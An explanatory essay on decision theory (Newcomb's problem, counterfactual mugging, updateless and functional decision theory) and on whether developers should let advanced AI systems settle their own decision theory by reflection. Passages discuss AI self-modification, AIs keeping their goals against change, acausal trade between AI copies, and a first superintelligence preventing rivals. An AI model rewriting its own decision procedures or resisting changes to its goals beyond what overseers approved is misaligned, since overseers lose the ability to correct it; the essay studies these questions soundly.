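# Leaving Decision Theory to the Reflection of Advanced AI Systems

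## What it means to leave decision theory to an AI

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what the chooser believes and values. Rival theories recommend the same choice in most everyday situations, but they differ when other agents can predict what the chooser will do, or reason so much like the chooser that each one's decision is good evidence of the other's. Advanced AI systems may face such situations far more often than people do, and philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. One proposal is that developers leave the question open for capable AI systems, which would examine how they make choices and change whatever they found to be flawed.

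Whether that is wise depends on what exactly the developers would be handing over, and so on what the theories disagree about.

### The word "if"

The theories share a core, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he had better not study. The mistake is easy to spot: studying makes passing more likely. A sound calculation weights each outcome by its probability *if* he studies, and compares the total with the same total for not studying:

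EU(study) = P(pass if study) × U(study and pass) + P(fail if study) × U(study and fail)

EU stands for expected utility, and U is how much the student values an outcome. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Nearly everyone agrees on this much, but they disagree about how to read the "if".

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" is about evidence. The agent supposes they have just learned that they are doing the act, and asks how likely each outcome now looks. The best act is the one that would be the best news about the world. In causal decision theory (CDT), the "if" is about influence. The agent asks what the act would bring about, holding fixed everything it can't influence. The best act is the one with the best expected effects. Studying is good news about the exam because it helps the student pass, so both theories give him the same advice. They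 can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a reliable predictor examined the player and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Nothing the player does now can change what the boxes contain.

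| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In CDT's calculation, the choice has no influence on the probability *p* that the million is in the opaque box, so *p* is the same for both options. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates this reasoning by imagining that the opaque box has no back, and that a friend of the player can see inside but cannot signal. Whether she sees a million or an empty box, the player gets $1,000 more by taking both.

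With EDT the calculation changes, because the choice is evidence about the prediction. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that the player takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the option is worth $990,000. Given that the player takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so the option is worth $10,000 plus the visible $1,000, or $11,000. Under EDT, taking one box is better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

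That low threshold is relevant to the common complaint that the problem is science fiction. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes set-ups that someone could in principle run today, in which a predictor uses ordinary statistical patterns in people and predicts well enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. Neal thinks taking both boxes is plainly right once the case is this concrete, but he also notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

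Logical decision theories (LDT), a newer family of views, also recommend taking one box, but for a different reason. They treat a choice as the output of a computation that others may also run or predict. *Newcomb's Problem*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the rule as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." The predictor has worked out, more or less accurately, what the player's way of deciding would yield, and the player is now working out the same thing. If the answer is "one box", the predictor probably reached it too, so the million is probably there. If the answer is "both", the box that could have held the million is probably empty. With 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as in the evidential calculation.

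EDT and LDT disagree in a medical case that Yudkowsky also describes. Most people who chew gum carry a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew. The gum itself is mildly protective. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among non-carriers, the rates are 8% and 11%. Chewing suggests that one has the gene, so EDT, on the usual reading, recommends not chewing. An agent following CDT chews because the gum helps and cannot change whether the agent has the gene. An agent following LDT also chews, because its genes don't depend on how it reasons about gum, unlike the contents of the predictor's box in Newcomb's problem, which depend on how the player reasons. Some defenders of EDT reply that an EDT agent with enough self-knowledge would chew as well, but Yudkowsky reports that proponents of this defence take it to favour choosing both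 boxes in Newcomb's problem.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the best-known member of the LDT family and argues for it largely by results. Followers of the theory end up richer than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, and better off than followers of EDT in a smoking version of the gum case. Causal theorists grant that one-boxers get rich, but answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, traces the dispute to the premise that how good a pattern of behaviour is for the agent settles whether it is rational. Someone who rejects this premise need not be persuaded by the one-boxers' winnings. More examples of the same kind will therefore not help much, which is one reason the problem has lasted.

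### The standard and the procedure

Causal theorists make one concession that matters a good deal for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Cultivating the disposition early enough causes the predictor to put the million in. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a person could irrevocably resolve to take one box before the predictor examined her, every theory would recommend doing so. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the gum case, because resolving not to chew would not change one's genes.

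"Decision theory" can refer to a standard for what makes a choice rational, or to a decision procedure, the method an agent actually uses to choose. A person who accepts CDT as the standard need not want an AI that uses CDT as its procedure. Building an AI is an act with effects, like any other, and if the AI will meet predictors, the AI with the best effects may well be one that takes one box. People who disagree about the standard can therefore agree, at least in some cases, about what to build.

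"Leaving decision theory to an AI" is ambiguous in the same way. A developer might let a system improve its decision procedure while it keeps judging the improvements by its original standard. Letting the system revise the standard as well is a larger step, because there is then no agreed standard for judging the result.

### Paying for a coin that has already landed

EDT and CDT give the same answer to a second puzzle, and many people who take one box in Newcomb's problem think that answer is wrong. Vladimir Nesov posed the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009.

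A predictor known to be honest and accurate tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns these terms only after the toss. The coin came up tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

Judged *ex ante*, meaning from the standpoint before the coin fell, being an agent who pays is an excellent deal:

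0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent who refuses gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so refusing is worth $0. Once the agent has seen tails, though, paying is a pure loss, because the $10,000 was available only on heads and Nesov stipulates that the offer will never come again. A CDT agent refuses because paying would cause nothing except the loss of $100. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows that the coin fell tails, so paying would be evidence only that it is $100 poorer. Yet either agent would have agreed to pay if asked the day before. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency: the agent makes a plan, learns something it had fully allowed for, and then does something else.

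Wei Dai proposed a remedy five months after Nesov's post. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to a string of data holding all its memories and observations. The algorithm must return an output, and anything else in the world that runs it on the same data, or predicts it, will get the same output. It should therefore return the output with the best combined results across all the places where that output appears, including the predictor's forecast. This idea became updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the whole plan that looked best before it made its observations, even after making them.

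*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) separates two ideas in updateless decision theory. The first is to choose among policies, where a policy specifies what to do upon each possible observation. In the counterfactual mugging, the two policies that matter are "pay on tails", with an expected value of $4,950, and "refuse on tails", with an expected value of $0. An updateless agent picks the better policy and uses the observation of tails only to look up what that policy prescribes. The second is the logical idea from Newcomb's problem, that identical algorithms give identical outputs and an agent should account for this when it considers what would happen if it chose differently. As of 2014, nobody had formalized this second idea in a fully satisfactory way, and Dai's version relies on an unexplained "mathematical intuition" module to estimate the consequences.

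An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's example, the agent must predict each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, and its best policy is to shift its prediction after every ball, exactly as an ordinary reasoner would. The two differ only when what an agent does after one observation affects how it fares after another. The logical theories also don't all agree on the mugging. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists UDT as paying and describes the recommendation of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory in the same family, as seemingly undefined.

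The advice to pay also depends on the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. A reader commenting on Nesov's post imagined a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to exactly the agents who would have refused to pay the original one. If *q* is the prior probability of meeting the rival, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *q*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only if *q* is below about 33%. Few people would set *q* nearly that high. But an updateless agent, unlike an ordinary reasoner, must still take the rival into account after meeting the first predictor, so a strange prior could lead it to strange policies for as long as it exists.

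### Copies, trades and self-revision

*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (Soares, 2014) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with two players in separate rooms. Each holds a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player, and each must decide, without communicating, whether to give the token away. Each player ends up with $200 if both give and $100 if both keep. If only one gives, the player who keeps gets $300 and the other gets nothing.

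Let *p* be the chance that the other player gives. For an agent following CDT, giving is worth $200 × *p* and keeping is worth $200 × *p* + $100, so it keeps its token. It does this even when the other player is an exact copy of itself, running the same program on the same inputs, so both keep their tokens and finish with $100 each. An agent following EDT or LDT gives to its copy, because their choices are bound to match and each gets $200 if both give but only $100 if both keep. An agent following EDT would still give if the other player made the same choice only 90% of the time, since giving would be worth $180 and keeping $120.

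*Acausal trade* is the general name for this sort of cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other but can predict or resemble each other. Without communication or enforcement, each does its part because it expects the other, reasoning in a similar way, to do the same. Under CDT, an agent has no reason to take part unless it arranged beforehand to be the kind of agent that does.

That last possibility is real for a program. Suppose an agent following CDT learns that somebody is about to copy it and set it to play the token game against the copy. If the agent leaves itself alone, it will get $100. If it rewrites itself now to give, the copy will inherit the change, and the agent will get $200. Because rewriting itself has the better effects, CDT recommends that the agent stop using CDT, as Soares and Fallenstein point out.

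*Reflection* is an agent's examination of its own standards and procedures, with the power to change them. *Self-modification* is the act of changing them, by editing its code or whatever else determines how it chooses. A feature is *reflectively stable* if an agent that has it would choose to keep it when free to rewrite itself. The usual example is a goal. A system that aims to make as much steel as possible would ordinarily keep that aim, since a version with another aim would make less steel. CDT as a procedure is not reflectively stable in a world with copies and predictors. A CDT agent in such a world would turn itself into a different kind of agent, which people in the field call "Son of CDT".

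### Why the question arises for AI

Human beings can mostly ignore all this because they cannot rewrite their own reasoning at will, cannot be duplicated, and can be predicted only roughly. A software system differs in all three respects. It may be able to modify itself or design its successors, and then the way it chooses will determine how later systems choose. *Updateless Decision Theory* treats this as a safety matter, because a dynamically inconsistent AI has an incentive to modify itself and self-modification is risky.

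Software is routinely copied, so an operator could actually set up the token game in an afternoon. Software is also easy to predict for anyone who has its code. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a system dealing with its own programmers, who understand it well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. That accuracy is more than enough to create a Newcomb-like problem.

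Anyone who has a program's code can also predict what it will do by running it. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a human would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. He adds that with such a simulation CDT would favour taking one box after all, because the chooser could not tell whether she was the real player or the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Being simulated may be quite ordinary for a program, so the right choice for an AI could differ from the right choice for a human in what looks like the same situation.

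Researchers have begun to put such puzzles to language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between similar models, includes multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems, one of them about exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma. It scores the similarity of two models by how often their answers match, compared with about 34% for two models answering at random. Matching answers show that two models say the same things about decision theory, but they are weaker evidence of how either would act with something at stake, because the standard a model endorses can differ from the procedure it follows.

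### The proposal and its rivals

Soares and Fallenstein raise the proposal to defer as an objection to their own line of research, asking "Why can't this problem be delegated to the system itself?" The idea is natural because an intelligent system has reason to improve how it makes decisions, and choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision. If the system will be better at such questions than its makers, they could work on something else.

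Developers who leave decision theory to an AI are still building a system, and that system will act on some *interim decision theory* while it reflects, whether they chose one or training happened to produce it. It will also reflect using the reasoning it already has. At some point there will be a *handover*, after which AI systems, rather than people, decide a given question.

There are four positions on whether and how to leave decision theory to AI. Those who favour delegation want developers to build a capable system, let it reflect, and accept the decision theory it arrives at, an example of what philosophers call indirect normativity. Others think people should settle decision theory, or at least its most consequential parts, before handing authority to AI systems. A third group would first make AI systems good at philosophy in general, and only then trust them with decision theory.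 A fourth would have humans lead the work on decision theory, with AI systems assisting, and hand over authority gradually.

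## The case for delegating the question to the AI

Developers may well build very capable AI systems before philosophers agree on a decision theory. People who favour delegation think that is tolerable. Developers expect a new system's memory, planning and learning to start out flawed and improve, and it would be odd if the system could examine every part of itself except how it makes choices. Philosophers worked through examples and found that CDT agents do badly against predictors. A capable AI could do the same, and it would have more reason to because its own money would be at stake.

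The most careful version of the proposal adapts a method that researchers first devised for an AI's values.

### Describing the search instead of the answer

*Indirect normativity* means describing a process of reflection and setting an AI's standards to whatever that process would conclude, instead of stating them directly. The EA Forum's reference page *Indirect normativity* gives the example of pointing an AI to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Similarly, a woman might write a will leaving her money to whichever charity her daughter judges best after a year of research. She can do this without knowing which charity is best, as long as she has good reason to trust her daughter's research.

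Yudkowsky (2004) presents an early and ambitious version of this case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and introduces it with an example. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew the relevant facts.

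A developer who asks for an AI that runs on CDT may be in Fred's position. She wants an AI that chooses well, and she asks for CDT because she guesses that choosing well means following it. If she is wrong, an AI that gives her CDT does what she asked but fails to give her what she wants.

Unlike opening a box, working out the right decision theory might take years, and Yudkowsky's next example is closer to that. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what code he would want a friendly AI to have. To answer it, he would have to learn several disciplines, face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. *Distance* is Yudkowsky's term for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to their present self. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard it; at a medium distance, only after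 long education and argument; and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. The right decision theory is probably at a medium distance from most developers, and could be further.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. If people would, on reflection, want this process to run differently, it may rewrite or replace itself. An AI built this way could also treat its initial decision theory as provisional.

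Yudkowsky warns that calling a process an extrapolation of Fred's volition doesn't make it one. He imagines a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads the answer from its waving leaves. He also says a young AI should not guess when reflection could end in many different places or when people's wishes contradict each other too badly. It should instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He wants the AI to give an extrapolated "no" more weight than an extrapolated "yes". If people's distant, wiser selves were alarmed by some acausal trade for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a fairly good reason to hold off, but similarly unexplained enthusiasm would be a poor reason to make the trade.

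### Decision theory on Bostrom's list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "indirect normativity", gives the general argument for it in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that people may not know what they want, what is in their interest or what is right, and that a guess based on present understanding is probably badly mistaken. A superintelligence would be better at cognitive work than people and might see past their confusions, so its makers should delegate to it part of the work of choosing its values.

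Later in the chapter, *Superintelligence* lists what the AI's makers would have to specify somehow, including the content of its goal, its decision theory, its epistemology (above all its prior), and whether people review its plans before it carries them out. Decision theory is separate from the goal on this list, and two AIs with the same values could still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

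The makers could specify the decision theory directly, by picking CDT, EDT, UDT or another theory, or indirectly, as the theory *D* they would have wanted the AI to use "had we thought long and hard about the matter". The AI would then have to find out what *D* is, and Bostrom gives it an interim theory, *D′*, to guide the search.

This definition has the advantage of not assuming that one decision theory is objectively correct. Even if there were no fact about whether CDT or EDT is correct, there could still be a fact about which theory the makers would have wanted after long thought. Bostrom considers a similar difficulty for an AI whose goal is to do what is morally right. He suggests that if the AI found no suitable moral truths, it could fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

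Bostrom also suggests starting the AI with a simplified decision theory that ignores "esoteric considerations" and replaces itself with a better one once certain criteria are met. Acausal trade would presumably count as esoteric. An AI that ignored it could still run a laboratory or write software, and would not act on any argument that some unseen agent was predicting it and wanted something from it. The makers would still have to write the criteria and decide which considerations to rule out, but these decision-theoretic judgements are much smaller than choosing the final theory.

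The chapter ends with the hope that a superintelligence with sound fundamentals need not be perfect, because it "would gradually repair itself" and then do as much good as if it had been perfect from the start. The case for delegation depends heavily on this claim, and on decision theory not being one of the fundamentals that must already be sound. Many researchers doubt this. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, has a section headed "Research that Cannot be Delegated". *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against relying on such shortcuts, since people could not learn to handle a superintelligence by trial and error.

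### Scoring actions instead of worlds

In Bostrom's version, the AI should look for *D*, but he leaves open how it should act while it is unsure what *D* is. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an answer. He had already tried to make indirect normativity precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012), which gave what was, to his knowledge, the first exact specification of a goal that an AI could pursue without restriction and without obviously terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, extends the approach from what an AI should want to how it should choose.

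Christiano starts with values. Suppose his preferences can be written as a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every possible world. He doesn't know what the function is, so he defines it indirectly:

*U*(*w*) = how good he would judge the world *w* to be, after an idealized process of reflection

A powerful AI should then take the action *a* that makes the expected value of *U* as high as possible:

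E[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)]

The last part is a problem because computing this number requires a probability for each world given that the AI does *a*, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to interpret "given that the AI does *a*." So although Christiano has been careful not to guess at his values, he still has to guess at a decision theory to use the formula.

So he moves the reflection. In place of *U*, which scores worlds, he defines a function *U′* that scores actions:

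*U′*(*a*) = how good he would judge the action *a* to be, after an idealized process of reflection

The AI takes the action with the highest expected *U′*. *U′* already reflects whatever Christiano would conclude about CDT and EDT after long thought, because his conclusion would affect how he judged the action. The AI only has to estimate the score, not know his conclusion, much as someone shopping for a friend estimates what the friend would think of each present.

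The formula for *U′* contains no "do(*a*)" because the AI uses the same probabilities for every action it is considering. In the calculation with *U*, the AI asks how probable each world is if it takes each possible action, and decision theories differ on how those probabilities should change from one action to the next. In the calculation with *U′*, the AI is uncertain about what a certain process of reflection would conclude about each action, and that doesn't change with the action it takes.

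Newcomb's problem illustrates this approach. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.3 to reflection ending up in favor of EDT and 0.7 to it ending up in favor of CDT. If reflection favors EDT, Christiano would score taking one box at 100 and taking both at 0. If it favors CDT, he would regard the contents of the boxes as settled, and score taking one box at 49 and taking both at 50.

| | Reflection sides with EDT (0.3) | Reflection sides with CDT (0.7) | Expected score |
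|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 100 | 49 | 64.3 |
| Take both boxes | 0 | 50 | 35 |

The AI takes one box even though it thinks CDT is more likely to be right. Taking one box is a small mistake if CDT is right, whereas taking both is a very large one if EDT is right. With these scores, the AI would take one box as long as it gave EDT a probability above about 1%.

These totals are valid only if the two columns use the same scale, so that a point from a reflective Christiano who had come to accept EDT is worth the same as a point from one who had come to accept CDT. Neither theory guarantees this. If the CDT scores had been 0 for one box and 50 for both, instead of 49 and 50, the totals would have been 30 and 35, and the AI would have taken both boxes.

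Newcomb's problem at least has a natural candidate for the scale. EDT and CDT agree on the value of a million dollars and disagree only about which probabilities to use, so each verdict can be stated in expected dollars. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT favours taking one box by $979,000, and CDT favours taking both by $1,000. An AI that scored actions this way would take one box even if it gave EDT's verdict only about one chance in a thousand of being correct. But a convinced causal theorist might object that the amount of money forgone does not measure how irrational it is to forgo it, and the definition of *U′* does not specify whether that objection should affect the score.

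The same arithmetic applies to the counterfactual mugging, where CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to hand over the $100, but paying is worth $4,950 on the updateless verdict. An AI that gave the updateless verdict a probability of 10% would value paying at 0.1 × $4,950 − 0.9 × $100, or $405, and would pay. Under this form of delegation, the AI therefore doesn't have to behave like a simple CDT agent while it is still reflecting, and can act partly on theories it has not yet accepted.

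That is attractive when the theory is respectable, but less so in general. If a bizarre theory had a one-in-a-million probability and assigned some action a billion points, it would add 1,000 points to that action's expected score, more than anything in the table above. Either the reflection has to produce scores within sensible limits, or somebody has to impose those limits.

*U′* can also accommodate Yudkowsky's cautious AI, because waiting is an action too. Suppose an AI is considering two irreversible commitments, and their scores after reflection are equally likely to be 100 and 0 or 0 and 100. Each has an expected score of 50. If stopping to consult its makers would score 60 either way, the AI stops and consults them. This is what Christiano means when he says that an AI uncertain about the outcome of reflection will behave sensibly in the meantime. An AI facing Newcomb's predictor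 can't wait, so it would have to act on its estimate.

### Whether the substitution works

Christiano admits that the move from *U* to *U′* "feels like a bit of a cheat". He defends it on the grounds that it avoids the philosophical risk of committing everyone to one account of what "the results of an action" means. A successful AI will still need algorithms for reasoning about the results of its actions, which no redefinition will supply. He thinks *U′* may even be easier to define than *U*, because actions are "close to home", whereas possible worlds are so vast that someone evaluating one might have to think for long enough to become a very different person.

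The scheme still depends on the AI's beliefs, because taking an expectation over *U′* requires probabilities for what reflection would conclude. Christiano hopes to leave beliefs to reflection along with decision theory, so that nobody has to choose a prior over possible worlds today. But the AI can't consult a reflection that hasn't happened, so until it does, the AI must estimate the conclusions with whatever way of forming beliefs it already has. His reply, in effect, is that any program able to estimate *U* could probably estimate *U′* just as well. That seems right, but a bad way of forming beliefs would do damage under either formula.

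The dispute between CDT and EDT can also come back. The example used the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 for both actions. But if the AI reasons rather like the person doing the idealized reflection, its own inclination to take one box is some evidence that the reflection would favour taking one box. Someone sympathetic to EDT might therefore say that the probabilities should change with the action. Christiano's formula rules this out by using an expectation that is not conditioned on the action. One could call that a small decision theory of its own, though it commits the AI to far less than building in CDT would.

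Christiano himself raises the worry that the idealized reflection might judge actions badly, because judging an action often requires foreseeing its consequences. Even a wise person may not be able to work out by reflection alone what a new drug does to the liver. He doesn't think this matters much, because the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI. If an action would turn out well for reasons the AI can't anticipate, the AI couldn't know that even a perfect judge would approve of it, so that approval couldn't guide the AI. He also thinks that working out the consequences of today's actions is much less demanding than determining which futures are good, which people who adopt indirect normativity already trust a process of reflection to do.

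The answer makes the reflection stronger as the AI gets stronger, which makes the word "idealized" somewhat less apt. If the AI understands biochemistry that no human does, the Christiano in the definition of *U′* must understand it too, and he begins to resemble the hunter-gatherer Fred after his years of education. This is a problem for indirect normativity in general, and defining *U* instead of *U′* would not avoid it.

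The difficulty Christiano takes most seriously is an engineering one. A superintelligent system will have to decide what to think about and for how long, since it is unlikely to score every possible action and pick the best. It may also consist of many parts that pursue their own goals. In such a system, "make the expected value of *U* as high as possible" might be a useful principle for coordinating the parts. One part could assign another the task of getting a bridge built, and the second could evaluate its plans by whether they end with a bridge, because both aim at the same states of the world. It's less clear that "do what reflection would approve of" can be divided this way. The second part would have to work out whether reflection would approve of each of its steps, including steps that make sense only as part of the larger plan.

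Christiano says in the Arbital essay that he has not resolved this. He thinks the best reason to study decision theory now is that it might help people see how a system's goal-directed behaviour arises from a mixture of rules of thumb and goal-seeking parts. But he thinks the case for studying it now is weaker and subtler than people often assume, and says he is "certainly not yet convinced that we can't delegate decision theory to an AI". He has argued only that nobody has shown delegation to be impossible, which does not establish that it would work.

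### Trusting an agent to replace itself

Christiano later defended delegation with a simpler argument that doesn't depend on *U′*. He was replying to Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had written about updatelessness and the successors that agents build for themselves. "Son of X" means the agent that X would turn itself into, as with CDT and Son of CDT.

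Garrabrant found such successors unsatisfying to think about, partly because they are hard to predict. To know what Son of X will do, people must work out what X will turn into and then how that new agent behaves, and they probably understand the new agent much less well than they understand X. He also complained that the successor has no rationale of its own, and suggested that anyone with a good reason to like it would have given it a better name.

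Christiano asked why this should make it a mistake to build X. People who trust X's decisions should trust its decision to replace itself with Son of X, and people who don't are in trouble whether or not X replaces itself. On this view, self-replacement needs no more scrutiny than any other important action. Garrabrant's complaint would be a good reason for a theorist to be dissatisfied with X, but not a reason to avoid building it.

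The argument is strongest against people who have no other objection to CDT. Suppose a developer is happy for a CDT agent to run a power grid, but becomes nervous on learning that it would rewrite itself if it expected to meet copies of itself or predictors of its behaviour. The agent would do this because it had concluded, by reasoning the developer accepts, that the rewritten version would have better effects. A developer who trusts the agent's judgement about the grid seems to have little reason to distrust its judgement about rewriting itself.

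Trust in someone's decisions usually has limits, though. A person who has watched an agent make thousands of good choices about electricity may still have little evidence about how it would choose a successor, which it may do only once. That choice also determines how the system makes all its later ones. And people can distrust some of an agent's decisions without being in the general trouble that Christiano describes. Someone who thinks CDT is mistaken only about predictors and copies would readily let a CDT agent schedule maintenance, but would worry about its choice of successor because predictors and copies are what would prompt it to choose one.

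In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski draws a less reassuring conclusion from the same facts. He argues that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one, and CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. He also discusses an agent's trust in its successor together with the question of when people can justifiably trust AI systems' decisions. Christiano's argument needs both kinds of trust, because people must trust X and X must be right to trust its successor. People should therefore trust the result only as far as the weaker kind of trust is justified.

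Opacity is also harder to avoid than one might think from Garrabrant's complaint. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of what the AI could do. An AI's reasons for changing its decision theory might be just as hard to follow. Delegating that decision is riskier, though, because a changed decision theory affects how the AI responds to being told that the change was a mistake, while the builders of a failed accelerator can try another design.

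In the same reply to Garrabrant, Christiano conceded that starting with a suboptimal decision theory would have a downside, but he thought other problems were far more pressing, such as getting an AI to learn and search for plans as its makers intend when they can check only a small part of what it does. He argued that failure on that problem would be fatal by default and that progress on decision theory would do little to prevent it. He also thought there was a reasonably good chance that a better understanding of AI systems that carry out particular tasks, or take the actions people would approve of, would make the decision-theoretic problems obsolete. His case for delegation is therefore partly about priorities, and even a researcher who thought delegation was risky might agree that she should spend the next year on something else.

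### If the first superintelligence wins anyway

Michael Cohen went further in a 2018 Facebook exchange with Yudkowsky. He put the probability above 99% that an aligned superintelligence built on CDT would bring about an "existential win", meaning roughly that humanity would survive with its future secure. He said he shared MIRI's outlook on nearly everything else. He accepted that the system would soon stop being a CDT agent, but he trusted whatever it became, as long as the CDT agent had chosen to hand over power. He wanted researchers to move from decision theory to problems such as how to give an AI goals about the world outside it, and how an agent that is part of the world can learn about it.

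Yudkowsky objected that agents following logical decision theories could exploit a CDT agent in bargaining, and that the successors it built would inherit the weakness. Cohen doubted this, but argued that it would not matter even if it were true. If the CDT system is the first of its kind and nothing limits its growth, he said, it will gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building a rival that could exploit it. If the system does have limits, it still counts as a win only if it can prevent the creation of anything capable of challenging it. Once researchers know how to build such a system, giving it a better decision theory gains them nothing. Cohen admitted that if he had to rely on this answer, he would be giving up much of his original position.

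Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought developers could plausibly get away with using a CDT agent for a first, limited job, such as preventing the next developer's AI from destroying the world, if the agent thought only about a narrow range of nearby matters, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. This resembles Bostrom's restricted starting theory, but delegation requires an agent that is free to reach a better theory through reflection, and Yudkowsky's agent would not be.

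Cohen's argument is valid for the case he describes, a single aligned system with no possible rival. It helps much less if several developers build comparable systems at about the same time, because each system's bargaining partners already exist when it starts to reflect. A system also can't prevent rivals from arising in places it will never reach, and those are the agents it would trade with acausally. Losing such trades need not threaten humanity's survival, so Cohen could still be right that the outcome would be a win. But he counts a future that gains everything such trades could offer the same as one that gains nothing from them, so the choice of decision theory could still matter a great deal to someone who cares how good the future is.

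## The case for settling decision theory before the handover

An AI can repair its decision theory only if it recognises the flaws. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI doubt that it would. They think an AI could be excellent at physics, engineering and strategy, carefully examine how it makes decisions, find nothing wrong, and still choose in ways its makers would regret. They therefore want people to understand decision theory well enough to choose an AI's initial decision theory deliberately, before AI systems become responsible for the question.

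### Settings an agent would keep

The argument begins with a concept from *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016). A feature of an AI that can modify itself is a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom* if it could be set in more than one way and the AI would choose to keep whichever setting it had.

His main example is what an agent values. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Both could reflect indefinitely without their values getting any closer. The definition does include the condition "other things being equal". Gandhi might take the pill, for example, if somebody were certain to massacre a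 village unless he did.

CDT doesn't fit the definition, because it isn't reflectively stable. But Yudkowsky thinks that both its successor, Son of CDT, and UDT do. If so, two AIs with identical goals could start from different theories, improve themselves as much as they wanted, and still differ permanently in how they choose. He says the same of an agent's prior.

Yudkowsky claims only that these theories "seem" to be stable, and his entry contains no proof. The definition also doesn't establish which setting is better, since Gandhi and the paperclip maker both satisfy it. Anyone who wants to settle decision theory in advance needs a separate argument that some of the stable settings are bad.

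### Faults in seeing and faults in choosing

Some faults go away as an AI improves. Yudkowsky's examples include a system that crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin and one that can't beat a human at poker. He says that mistakes in computer vision in a sense fix themselves once an AI is advanced enough, but mistakes in decision theory don't, and he gives this as one reason MIRI studies decision theory.

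Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why vision is the easier case. Almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to see better, because it needs an accurate picture of the world to achieve that goal. A capable automated engineer could also do good work on computer vision even if its own eyesight were poor. An AI steering a ship might mistake a dolphin for a buoy, but it would recognize its mistake when the dolphin swam away.

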